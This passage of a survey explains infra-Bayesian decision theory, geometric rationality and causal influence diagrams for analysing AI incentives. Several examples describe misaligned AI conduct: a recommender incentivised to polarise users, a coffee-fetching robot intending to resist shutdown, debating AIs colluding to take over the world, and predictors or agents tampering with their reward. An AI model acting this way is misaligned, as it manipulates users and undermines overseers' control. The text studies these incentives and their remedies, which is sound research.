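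Small changes make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or if the actions form a general polytope. In most of these cases, finding the best action is hard even for someone who knows the true law. In another example, finding the best action is easy once the law is known, but learning is still hard.

Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) applies incomplete hypotheses to prediction. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for every item, and the learner may also predict several labels. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right label and contains only labels allowed by the true hypothesis, which the learner doesn't know.

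These theorems partly answer Matolcsi's complaint. They match the growth rates of classical theory under a much weaker assumption about the environment, but their standard of success is easier to meet. They don't solve the problem of traps, which infra-Bayesianism was not designed to address. An efficient learner for robust Markov decision processes is also still missing.

### Is the agent too pessimistic?

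Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious, using a two-armed bandit whose arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the better arm occasionally loses 1,000. Their infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents had a prior about it.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret |
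|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster a badly wrong prior causes, but a Bayesian with a good prior does as well or much better. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent loses about as much as an agent that takes the worse arm a hundred times in a row. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how much the designers trust their prior.

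Matolcsi objects that an infra-Bayesian agent may not know what to do when things go well. He imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. It stubs its toe in the rain, which is what it expects from Murphy. Then the sun comes out and it finds a coin. None of its laws required Murphy to allow this, and the good luck outweighs the harm Murphy could do by tricking it into touching the stove. The agent has no plan for this situation, so it might as well touch the stove. Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because a law that explains most of the good luck would remove the confusion.

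An obvious repair is a law that limits how bad the rest of the world can be on average, but it is hard to choose the period to average over. A limit over any fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole life would depend on how long the agent expects to live, and the agent could then have to keep burning itself for half its life to test a law such as "after enough burns, the stove turns things to gold".

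Kosoy replies that the agent is pessimistic only within each hypothesis, or law, and still weighs the laws against each other. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.1 to a law under which a meteor destroys everything whatever the agent does. That law lowers the value of every action equally, so the agent's choice depends on the other laws. The reply works only if the agent can put a weight on the meteor. If the meteor is one of the possibilities within a single law, the agent plans for it as though it were certain. Much therefore depends on choosing good laws and weights, which is the LTA's unsolved problem of the prior.

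Matolcsi also doubts that any ideal theory will describe the first dangerous AI systems. He asks whether a better theory of optimisation would have helped Napoleon's schoolteacher raise a peaceful citizen. Kosoy expects real systems to approximate infra-Bayesian agents closely enough for the theory to give useful insights, but neither has conclusive evidence.

### What physicalism adds and costs

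Infra-Bayesian physicalism applies infra-Bayesianism to Cartesian privilege, the way AIXI describes the universe from its own point of view. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) discusses it as an approach to naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a universe that contains the agent. Even if the laws of physics are short, AIXI needs a long "bridge rule" to pick out its own observations from everything else in the universe. Physicalist hypotheses, which are about computations and their results, don't need a bridge rule.

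The agent's utility function also refers to computations, which helps when its picture of the world changes. An AI that values "humans" as basic objects might lose track of its goal after learning that everything consists of atoms. If it instead values certain computations, it can still look for them in a world made of atoms.

This requires the controversial assumption that everything valuable is a computation. Matolcsi notes that the agent would see nothing wrong with simulating the moments of someone's life a thousand years apart. The mathematics is also very difficult, and he struggled to calculate even the simplest examples.

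His most serious objection concerns the monotonicity principle, under which no computation can have negative value. The agent would torment people for eons in return for an ice cream, because the ice cream has some value and the torment counts as zero at worst. The principle also undermines other alignment proposals, as Kosoy herself has pointed out. In a debate between two AI systems, the two sides' utilities should always add up to zero. But if running more computations can never lower either utility, then neither can ever change. Physicalist debaters would do better to take over the world together and run both their programs with the input "I won the debate".

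Kosoy suggested that a finite universe would limit the damage, since any region used for torment could have held something better. Matolcsi replied that the agent would still enslave people if that helped it reach more of the universe sooner. He argues that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same principle under one fairly natural assumption. He advises researchers to look first for a theory of Occam's razor that doesn't use infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy has instead revised physicalism to avoid the principle, and the revised version can still translate physical theories, including quantum theory, into statements about computations.

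## Geometric rationality

Infra-Bayesianism breaks the VNM independence axiom because an agent may not know the probabilities it faces. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) rejects the same axiom for the sake of fairness between people, or between the parts of one agent. The proposal uses the geometric average for betting, bargaining, belief and exploration.

### An average that multiplies

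The ordinary, or arithmetic, expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. The **geometric expectation** raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G[X] = exp(E[log X]) = x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂ · …

If a coin toss pays $2 or $8, its arithmetic expectation is $5 and its geometric expectation is √(2 × 8) = $4. The two are equal when the amount is certain, but the geometric expectation is lower whenever the amount is uncertain, so someone who maximises it is more cautious than someone who maximises the arithmetic expectation.

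The quantity cannot be negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Zero has no logarithm either, but Harwood points out in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* that the product is still defined, and any chance of a zero makes the whole expectation zero.

Geometric expectation also needs a meaningful zero. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies every geometric expectation by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a constant can reverse the ranking. A sure $4.50 beats the coin toss, which is worth $4. But if the person already has $10 and counts total wealth, the toss is worth √(12 × 18), or about $14.70, and beats a sure $14.50. Wealth has a natural zero, so Garrabrant applies the method to "natural features" of the world or the self. Utility is harder to use because the VNM axioms fix neither its zero nor its unit.

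### Kelly betting

Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a gambler can bet on it at even odds. Staking a fraction *f* of their wealth on heads multiplies it by 1 + *f* with probability 0.6 and by 1 − *f* with probability 0.4. The geometric expectation of this factor is

(1 + *f*)^0.6 · (1 − *f*)^0.4,

which is highest where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), at *f* = 0.2.

| Stake | Arithmetic expectation | Geometric expectation |
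|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.015 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.020 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 0.998 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0 |

The Kelly criterion is the rule to choose the stake with the highest geometric expectation, here 20%, which gives growth of about 2% a round. The usual argument for it relies on repetition. Someone who starts with $100 and stakes everything for ten rounds ends with $619 on average, from a 0.6% chance of $102,400 and a 99.4% chance of nothing. A Kelly bettor who wins six of the ten rounds ends with $122. In the long run, the Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone with an essentially different strategy. Defenders of the arithmetic average accept this theorem but reply that the rare enormous win makes up for all the ruined gamblers.

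Harwood relates the Kelly criterion to ergodicity economics, an approach associated with Ole Peters, which distinguishes average wealth across many people from the growth of one person's wealth over time. Suppose a population of one million either grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% each generation, with equal chances. The arithmetic expectation grows by 5% a generation and reaches about 132 million after 100 generations. The geometric expectation of the growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, which leaves about 5,000 people over the same period. But the argument from growth over time supports the geometric average only when gains and losses compound, and it supports the arithmetic average if every round has the same fixed stakes.

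Garrabrant gives a different argument, which applies even to a single bet. Before the toss, the gambler acts for two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. If each owns a share of the $100 in proportion to its probability, the first bets its $60 on heads and the second bets its $40 on tails. The bets partly cancel, leaving $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake.

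This way of betting also makes the boundaries between agents irrelevant. In Garrabrant's example, his friend Kelly has $100 and thinks tails is 90% likely, so Kelly bets $80 on tails. Garrabrant and Kelly's combined net bet is $60 on tails. Marge, who has $200 and considers the two friends equally likely to be right, puts the chance of tails at 65% and also bets $60 on it.

The coin lands heads, leaving Garrabrant with $120 and Kelly with $20. Marge updates by Bayes' rule and now trusts Garrabrant over Kelly by 6 to 1, the same ratio as their wealth. In the next round, she bets $8 on heads, again matching the net bet of the other two. If each of the three had instead staked everything in the first round on the side they thought likelier, the friends' bets would have cancelled and Marge would have put $200 on tails.

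Dividing the money between the two selves works only if a bookmaker offers both sides at fair odds. If a winning dollar earns only 95 cents, the selves' separate bets leave the gambler with $117 after heads and $78 after tails. A single bet of $17.89 on heads also leaves $117 after heads, but $82.11 after tails. The selves should therefore negotiate instead of betting separately, and Garrabrant has them use Nash bargaining.

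### Bargaining, belief and exploration

In **Nash bargaining**, the parties choose the option, or lottery over options, that maximises the product of their expected gains over what each would get without an agreement. They can give some parties more influence by raising each gain to a power, and if the powers add up to one, the product is a geometric expectation. Garrabrant interprets each power as the probability that someone choosing from behind a veil of ignorance will turn out to be that party.

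Multiplication removes the need to compare different people's utilities. Suppose Ann and Bob divide a day between their projects, and a whole day is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Bob, each on their own scale. The product is highest when each gets half a day, which gives Ann 5 and Bob 0.5. Doubling all of Ann's numbers would not change this split, whereas maximising the sum would give her the whole day just because her numbers are larger.

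Garrabrant shows that this solution also reconciles utilitarianism, which maximises total utility, with egalitarianism, which maximises the utility of the worst-off person. If utilities are rescaled so that Ann's 5 and Bob's 0.5 each count as one unit, no other division has a higher total, and every other division leaves someone with less than one unit. The result about totals holds generally because the logarithm has a slope of 1 at the value 1, so a small change that raised the total would also raise the average logarithm, which is already at its maximum.

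The **logarithmic score** rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes that rain is 60% likely and reports a probability *q* maximises the expected score by maximising *q*^0.6 · (1 − *q*)^0.4, which is highest at the honest report, 0.6. The Kelly problem has the same form. Betting a share *q* of one's wealth on heads and the rest on tails turns each dollar into 2*q* or 2(1 − *q*), so the quantity to maximise differs only by a factor of 2. Maximising the arithmetic expectation of the probability given to what happened would instead mean reporting that rain is certain.

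Bayes' rule follows from the same principle. When an observation rules out some possible worlds, the forecaster chooses the new probabilities with the highest geometric expectation under the old ones. Setting the probability of the excluded worlds to exactly zero would give every candidate distribution a score of zero, so Garrabrant lets their total probability approach zero and takes the limit. If three worlds have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the observation rules out the third, the other two get 0.625 and 0.375, as Bayes' rule requires.

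This is a roundabout way to derive a familiar rule, but the method also works in cases the rule doesn't cover. For example, a forecaster can use it to look for the best probabilities under which two events are independent, or to combine hypotheses that describe the world at different levels of detail.

**Thompson sampling** is a method for learning which of several actions is best. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. If there is a 60% chance that the left arm of a slot machine is the better one, the agent pulls it 60% of the time. Garrabrant derives this from a geometric expectation by maximising the product of the probabilities of taking the best action under each hypothesis, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses.

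Thompson sampling fits less closely because the geometric average is no longer taken over reward. It first finds the action with the highest ordinary expected reward under each hypothesis, and the geometric average then distributes influence among those actions. One reader showed the problem this can cause with the example of a suitcase that has a six-digit lock. A correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess 1, and passing 9. A random guess has an expected value barely above 1, so passing is better. But under each hypothesis about the combination, the best action is to enter that combination, so Thompson sampling never passes.

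Thompson sampling has an advantage in exploration. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that one path probably leads to wolves. If it maximises expected reward, it may never take the path and discover its mistake, whereas an agent using Thompson sampling will sometimes try it. However, if the wolves are real, the path is a trap in Kosoy's sense.

### A coin toss that beats both outcomes

For a group, the geometric rule computes each member's ordinary expected utility, then takes the geometric average across members. Suppose one outcome gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, and another gives Ann 0 and Bob 1. Each outcome scores √(1 × 0) = 0. A fair coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of ½ and scores √(½ × ½) = ½, so the rule ranks the toss above both outcomes.

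This breaks the independence axiom. The outcome that favours Ann and the outcome that favours Bob are tied, so the axiom requires them to stay tied when each is mixed half and half with the outcome that favours Bob. But mixing the outcome that favours Ann with the one that favours Bob gives the fair coin, which scores ½, while mixing the outcome that favours Bob with itself leaves it unchanged, with a score of 0.

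Garrabrant defends the break with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice considers about as good as Boston. The story has no numbers, but these fit it (leaving out the square roots, which don't affect the ranking):

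| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 7.4 | 16.28 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

If the couple had to choose between Boston and Atlanta, they would choose Boston. When a job might take them to California, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does so well in expectation that it is fair to favour Alice if the job falls through.

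The obvious objection is dynamic inconsistency. If Bob doesn't get the job, Boston scores 6 and Atlanta 3, so a couple who recalculated would pay a penny to change their plan, as in a money pump. Garrabrant answers that they wouldn't recalculate, because they chose a policy for every outcome and stick to it. The infra-Bayesian agent in the urn example does the same.

That stops the money pump, but it makes today's choice depend on how likely the job used to be. With the numbers in the table, Atlanta is the better alternative only if the job had more than a 37.5% chance, so a couple who can't remember whether they had thought it 30% or 80% likely can't tell which city to choose. Garrabrant adds that a couple who never discussed the alternative could still follow the plan they would have made, so they would also have to decide how far back to imagine the planning. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*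 (2025), a later reconstruction by another writer, sides with the couple but treats this dependence on the past as an unsolved problem.

Garrabrant's readers raised three other objections. One was that Bob could compensate Alice, which might leave both better off than a fixed promise to live in Atlanta. Garrabrant replied that the example assumes adequate compensation isn't possible, which is reasonable for a decision about where to spend a lifetime.

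Another was that the couple's utility could depend on whether Bob got the job offer as well as on where they live. "Atlanta after a lost offer" is then a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", and the couple no longer violate the axiom. But nearly any preference can satisfy the axioms if the outcomes are described finely enough, as in the example of the twitching creature, so redescribing the outcomes doesn't settle whether the couple are reasonable.

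The third objection was that a couple's procedure for making decisions is not a preference. Garrabrant, who thinks a single person can reasonably balance different desires in the same way, had asked a reader why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. The reader cited John Harsanyi, who proved in the 1950s that if a group obeys the VNM axioms and respects its members' unanimous preferences, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The reader concluded that other rules may be useful for governing a group, but that calling them a form of rationality only confuses people.

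A weighted sum of utilities can reproduce the couple's plan. If they divide Alice's utilities by 2.2 and Bob's by 7.4, which are their expected utilities under the plan, Atlanta scores 1.50 and Boston 1.31. These scores stay the same after the job falls through, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser with these weights would carry out the plan without remembering the lost offer. Fairness would affect only the choice of weights, much as the contract in *Why Not Subagents?* turns a committee into a single maximiser. But no weighted sum can rank the fair coin above both of its outcomes.

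Another reader raises a similar question about two AI systems that merge. One wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants the same for staples. If they build a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less likely goal has no reason to agree. Both would accept a successor that valued a fair lottery. But they could also toss a coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser for the winner, in which case only the agreement has to be geometric.

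### Where the zero comes from

The couple's scores also depend on what each of them would get without an agreement, which was assumed to be 0. Suppose Alice would get 2 instead. Her gain is then 1 in Atlanta and 0 in Boston, so Atlanta scores 1 × 1 = 1 and Boston scores 0 × 3 = 0. This reverses the ranking of the two cities, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

An option that leaves one party worse off by 2 and the other by 3 has a product of (−2) × (−3) = +6, so the parties must exclude such options before they multiply. With three parties, it isn't clear what happens without an agreement, since two of them might cooperate and leave out the third. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* therefore assumes that everyone would act alone. Garrabrant acknowledges in the last post of the series that where the zero points come from is an open question.

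Outcomes worth zero are a problem for the geometric expectation even with a single agent. Harwood considers gambles in which a population either doubles or dies out. An agent that maximises expected population would accept a 51% chance of doubling and a 49% chance of extinction, which most people would find reckless. An agent that maximises the geometric expectation would reject that gamble, but it would also reject one with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, and it would give a score of zero to both a 1% and a 99% chance of extinction. This violates the continuity axiom. According to *Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility*, the forum version of the argument, such an agent can also be led into choices that almost certainly leave it worse off. One commenter replied that this is not a true money pump because the loss is only almost certain.

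### When a geometric average changes nothing

In the umbrella example, going without an umbrella gave a 70% chance of utility 10 and a 30% chance of utility 0, so its expected utility was 7. Carrying one gave a certain utility of 8. Suppose the walker replaces each utility *U* with *V* = 2^*U*. The geometric expectation of *V* is 1024^0.7 × 1^0.3 = 2⁷ = 128 without the umbrella and 2⁸ = 256 with it. The ranking is the same because the geometric expectation of 2^*U* is always 2 to the power of the expected utility.

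*Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) proves that an agent satisfies the VNM axioms exactly when the geometric expectation of some positive function *V* represents its preferences. The same is true of the harmonic average and many other averages. Describing an agent as maximising a geometric expectation therefore tells us no more about it than saying that it satisfies the VNM axioms.

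Garrabrant accepts, for example, that a Kelly bettor is an ordinary expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Harwood still thinks the arithmetic and geometric averages differ in meaning, because two people could agree on how good every outcome is and disagree only about gambles. A commenter on the forum version objected that anyone writing down these values for a robot would first ask how the robot would average them. This objection is strong if the agent obeys the VNM axioms, because no one can then tell from its behaviour which average it uses.

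Geometric rationality goes beyond the axioms by mixing two averages, arithmetic over chance and geometric over people. If both are geometric, they become a single average, and the fair coin scores zero like its outcomes. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests that taking logarithms would turn a bargaining team into an expected utility maximiser, but this works only for the outer average, the one over people. The logarithm of a member's expected utility is not the expectation of a logarithm, so a lottery can score higher than any of its outcomes.

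A theory that uses both arithmetic and geometric averages needs a boundary between them. Garrabrant describes the groups within which values are added as places where the parts may exploit each other for the sake of the total. If a group is too large, one member with extreme utilities can take everything. If the groups are too small, the agent spreads its actions among its goals and never really maximises anything. Garrabrant thinks the right boundary depends on the context and gives no rule for finding it.

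### Theory or toolbox?

Garrabrant defines geometric rationality as a "cluster of techniques and behaviors" that "arguably" includes Bayesian updating. The series ends with the statement that there is no unified theory yet. Garrabrant had delayed publishing it in the hope of working out firmer foundations, but published it without them.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* tries to turn the cluster into a design for an agent. It starts with ordinary expected utility maximisers, each with its own world model, and joins them into a team that maximises the weighted product of their gains. The team observes, decides and acts, so it counts as an agent too. Ideally, teams could form larger teams by the same rule, and the grouping wouldn't affect the result, as it didn't for Marge and her friends.

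In general, bargaining as teams can lead to a different choice than bargaining as individuals. Suppose two teams can choose a project that gives each a score of 4, or one that gives the first team 9 and the second 2. If all the members bargained together, they would multiply the scores, get 16 and 18, and choose the second project. But if each team could score 1 without the other, the teams would subtract 1 from each score before multiplying, get 3 × 3 = 9 and 8 × 1 = 8, and choose the first. The choice again depends on the zero point, because forming a team creates a new one.

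The reconstruction also looks for agents that are geometric at every level, built from parts that each count one thing, such as dollars. Many goals don't have this form, such as keeping a body at 98.6 °F. For that goal, *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* combines one part that values the temperature *t* with another that values 197.2 − *t*. The product of these two quantities peaks at 98.6, but the construction fails below 0 and above 197.2, where one of them is negative. It also leaves open what such parts would know about the world and which actions they would control.

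Geometric rationality is a family of mathematically related techniques. The same expression gives the Kelly stake, the honest forecast and the frequencies of Thompson sampling. Its one substantive proposal about agents is that a group or a divided mind may reasonably prefer a lottery to any of its possible outcomes. But the framework assumes world models and utilities, and does not address when a system has them.

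## Causal influence diagrams as a shared language

Like geometric rationality, causal influence diagrams (CIDs) take agents and their utilities as given, but they show what each agent can see, what it controls and what it gets rewarded for. A researcher can often use the diagram to work out which parts of the world an agent might have reason to influence, without knowing the exact probabilities or utilities.

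### From causal graphs to influence diagrams

A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Low air pressure, for example, brings rain and makes a barometer's needle fall, so arrows run from pressure to both rain and the needle. The needle helps predict rain, but pushing it down with a finger doesn't make it rain. Such a push is an **intervention**, which sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. It can affect only the variables downstream of the one it sets.

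In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random term that stands for everything the graph leaves out. One can use such a model to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether it would have rained today if the pressure had been higher. To do this, one keeps today's values of the random terms, changes the pressure and recalculates the other variables.

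Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them in the opposite direction, to predict how a machine-learning system will behave if training makes it optimal for its objective. Their diagrams have three kinds of node:

- chance nodes, usually circles, for facts about the environment;
- decision nodes, usually squares, for what the agent chooses;
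- utility nodes, usually diamonds, for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises.

An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an **information link**, meaning the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. A decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy. Adding the policy turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model, which anyone who knows the other functions can use to calculate the expected utility.

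### Reading incentives from the graph

Suppose a university trains a system to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grades. The system sees each applicant's school and gender but not their race. In this example, gender has no effect on grades.

A variable has **value of information** if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by seeing it before deciding. To test for this, one adds an information link from the variable to the decision and checks whether the variable could still carry information about the utility, given the decision and everything else the agent sees. A path is blocked by a known variable in the middle of a causal chain or by a known common cause. Where two arrows meet at a variable, the path is blocked unless the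 agent knows that variable or one of its effects. The school has value of information, but gender does not, and neither does race, because race affects grades only through the school, which the system already knows.

A variable has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy would respond to some change in it. The test for one removes the information links from useless observations, then looks for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision. The test removes the link from gender but leaves the path from race through school to the prediction. Every optimal predictor therefore treats applicants differently by race, even though race is not one of its inputs.

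If the designers remove the school from the system's inputs, the response incentive on race disappears. But race then gains value of information, because no other input carries information about the school. If a new input correlated with race, the system would have a reason to use that input.

An agent has an **instrumental control incentive** on a variable if its decision can affect its utility through that variable. The criterion is a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to a utility node. A related concept, value of control, covers variables that the agent would like to set but may be unable to influence.

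Everitt and colleagues prove that these criteria are sound and complete. Soundness means that if the graph doesn't meet the criterion, no choice of functions and probabilities can produce the incentive. Completeness means that if the graph does meet it, at least one choice produces the incentive, so no test that uses only the graph can be more precise. Meeting the criterion therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but the graph gives no information about its strength, and in a particular system it may be very weak or absent.

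### A recommender that changes its user

A content recommender chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. It has a model of the user's original opinions, and its posts may change those opinions. The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → model of opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

The path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive. With some made-up numbers, suppose the recommender can show a hundred varied posts or a hundred polarising ones:

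| Posts | Clicks if opinions stay the same | Clicks once the posts have had their effect |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 50 | 50 |
| Polarising | 40 | 70 |

The recommender chooses the polarising posts because they get 70 clicks, while the varied posts get 50. If the user had kept the opinions they would have had after seeing the varied posts, the polarising ones would have got only 40 clicks. The difference of 30 comes entirely from the change in opinions. The formal definition uses the same comparison. The agent's decision stays fixed, the variable takes the value it would have had under another decision, and the test is whether the expected utility changes.

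The proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Influenced opinions then no longer affect the utility, so the recommender has no incentive to change the user's opinions. It now compares 50 with 40 and chooses the varied posts.

This removes a reason to change the user's opinions, but it doesn't prevent the change. If the user's original opinions led the model to predict 60 clicks for the polarising posts, the recommender would show them, and the opinions would shift as a side effect. *Agent Incentives* also warns that the prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user. One suggestion is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered alone.

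### Safety proposals in one notation

Proposals for safe AI tend to come with their own concepts and assumptions, which makes them hard to compare. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the main proposals of the time for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a single notation. The proposals included the following:

| Proposal | What determines the reward |
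|---|---|
| Reward modelling | A model trained on human feedback |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Human preferences, which the AI has to infer |
| Counterfactual oracle | Accuracy in a world where nobody reads the answer |
| Debate | A person's verdict on two systems' arguments |
| Iterated amplification | Agreement with an answer that a person pieces together with help from weaker systems |
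| Comprehensive AI services | A separate short-term objective for each service |

In both reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns what a person wants, but the diagrams differ in how the person's preferences affect the reward. In the cooperative version, the preferences determine the reward directly and the AI never sees it, whereas in reward modelling they determine it only through the person's feedback. Because that feedback also depends on what the AI has done, a path runs from the AI's actions through the feedback to later rewards, much like the recommender's path through opinions.

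The notation also helps show why a remedy works. Suppose traders trust a system that predicts share prices. If it predicts that a company's shares will soon be worthless, the prediction may cause the company to collapse, and the system then gets full reward for accuracy. The diagram has a path from the prediction through the state of the world to the reward. A counterfactual oracle gets its reward from a world in which nobody read the prediction, so this path no longer exists.

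Some proposals fitted the diagrams badly. Each of the many narrow systems in comprehensive AI services can be represented as an agent, but the collection as a whole isn't naturally one. Everitt and colleagues add that diagrams of rational agents don't clearly show problems caused by limited computing power or misleading inputs.

The comparison produced few new results. Researchers already knew about self-fulfilling predictions and agents that tamper with their own reward, and the paper presents both as known problems. The benefit was a shared language that let readers see exactly where two proposals differed without first learning two vocabularies.

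### Several agents

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to games in 2003, giving each agent its own decision and utility nodes. Later work added causal models to produce structural causal games. Because each agent's best policy may depend on the other agents' policies, the analyst looks for an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

Causal games also distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. For example, firms can adapt to a tax that a government announces before they set their prices, but a tax imposed afterwards may leave them with prices that are no longer optimal.

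The notation has spread a little beyond AI safety. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds a framework on this line of work and says that economics has been slow to adopt causal graphs.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the approach has difficulty with interacting agents. They imagine two mice competing for cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse may be reasoning about it in the same way. Methods for solving such games exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the calculation of equilibria, but the diagrams can still be used to describe a game.

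### Finding the agents by experiment

In all these examples, the modeller decides which nodes are decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tries to replace that judgement with experiments. It counts a system as an agent if the system would switch to another policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

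The main example is a mouse that stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the square it intended 75% of the time and in the other square otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left.

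The method gives every variable a second node for its **mechanism**, the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records which ones respond. The mouse's decision rule responds to the rule for the cheese and to the slipperiness of the ice. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The cheese has no further effects to cut off, so the algorithm labels it a utility and the mouse's choice a decision.

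Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, a reinforcement learning training process usually counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually doesn't, because it no longer adapts. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals. The definition is very different from Altair's, which is based on finding a world model and a planner inside the policy.

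The algorithm provably recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents play optimally after every intervention and that the experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule. It can fail when the assumptions don't hold. The algorithm labels a person and a robot as a single agent if they share a utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The method also exposed a flaw in the analysis of the recommender. If the model that predicts clicks learns from records of past users, as is common in practice, a change in how users react to polarising posts would change its predictions, and so the recommender's choice. In the made-up example, records of already polarised users could lead the model to predict 70 clicks, and the recommender would choose the polarising posts again. The diagram of the remedy is the same whether or not the model learns this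 way, but the incentives differ.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues concede that this casts doubt on how reliably incentives can be read from graphs. They answer that the criteria are trustworthy only when the mechanisms of all non-decision variables are independent of everything else in the model. That is often a reasonable assumption, but an ordinary CID doesn't show whether it holds.

Paul Christiano had raised a related doubt about actor-critic systems, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor chooses actions using those estimates. One plausible diagram treats only the critic as an agent, whose goal is to make accurate estimates. In that diagram, the system has no incentive to influence the world or the reward, although in practice it tries to influence both. The algorithm instead finds two agents, and the criteria for a single agent don't apply to them. A coarser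 diagram that merges the two agents shows the expected incentives.

### Intention and deception

Unlike an incentive, which concerns what an optimal agent could gain, intention concerns why an agent acted as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed under it.

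Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurance were certain to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends the payment. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend its destruction, even if he foresaw it. When several outcomes together motivate an action, the definition uses a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good.

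Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, a path from the decision through the outcome to the utility. A robot that fetches coffee therefore intends to resist being switched off if it must do so to get the coffee. This theorem connects a concept from philosophy to one from incentive analysis, and it would have been hard to state without a common notation.

An observer can test whether an agent intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, one agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still headed for the right-hand end, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

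Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user an ambulance.

Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the text's subject. Adding a sentence to a prompt rarely guarantees an outcome without also changing something else.

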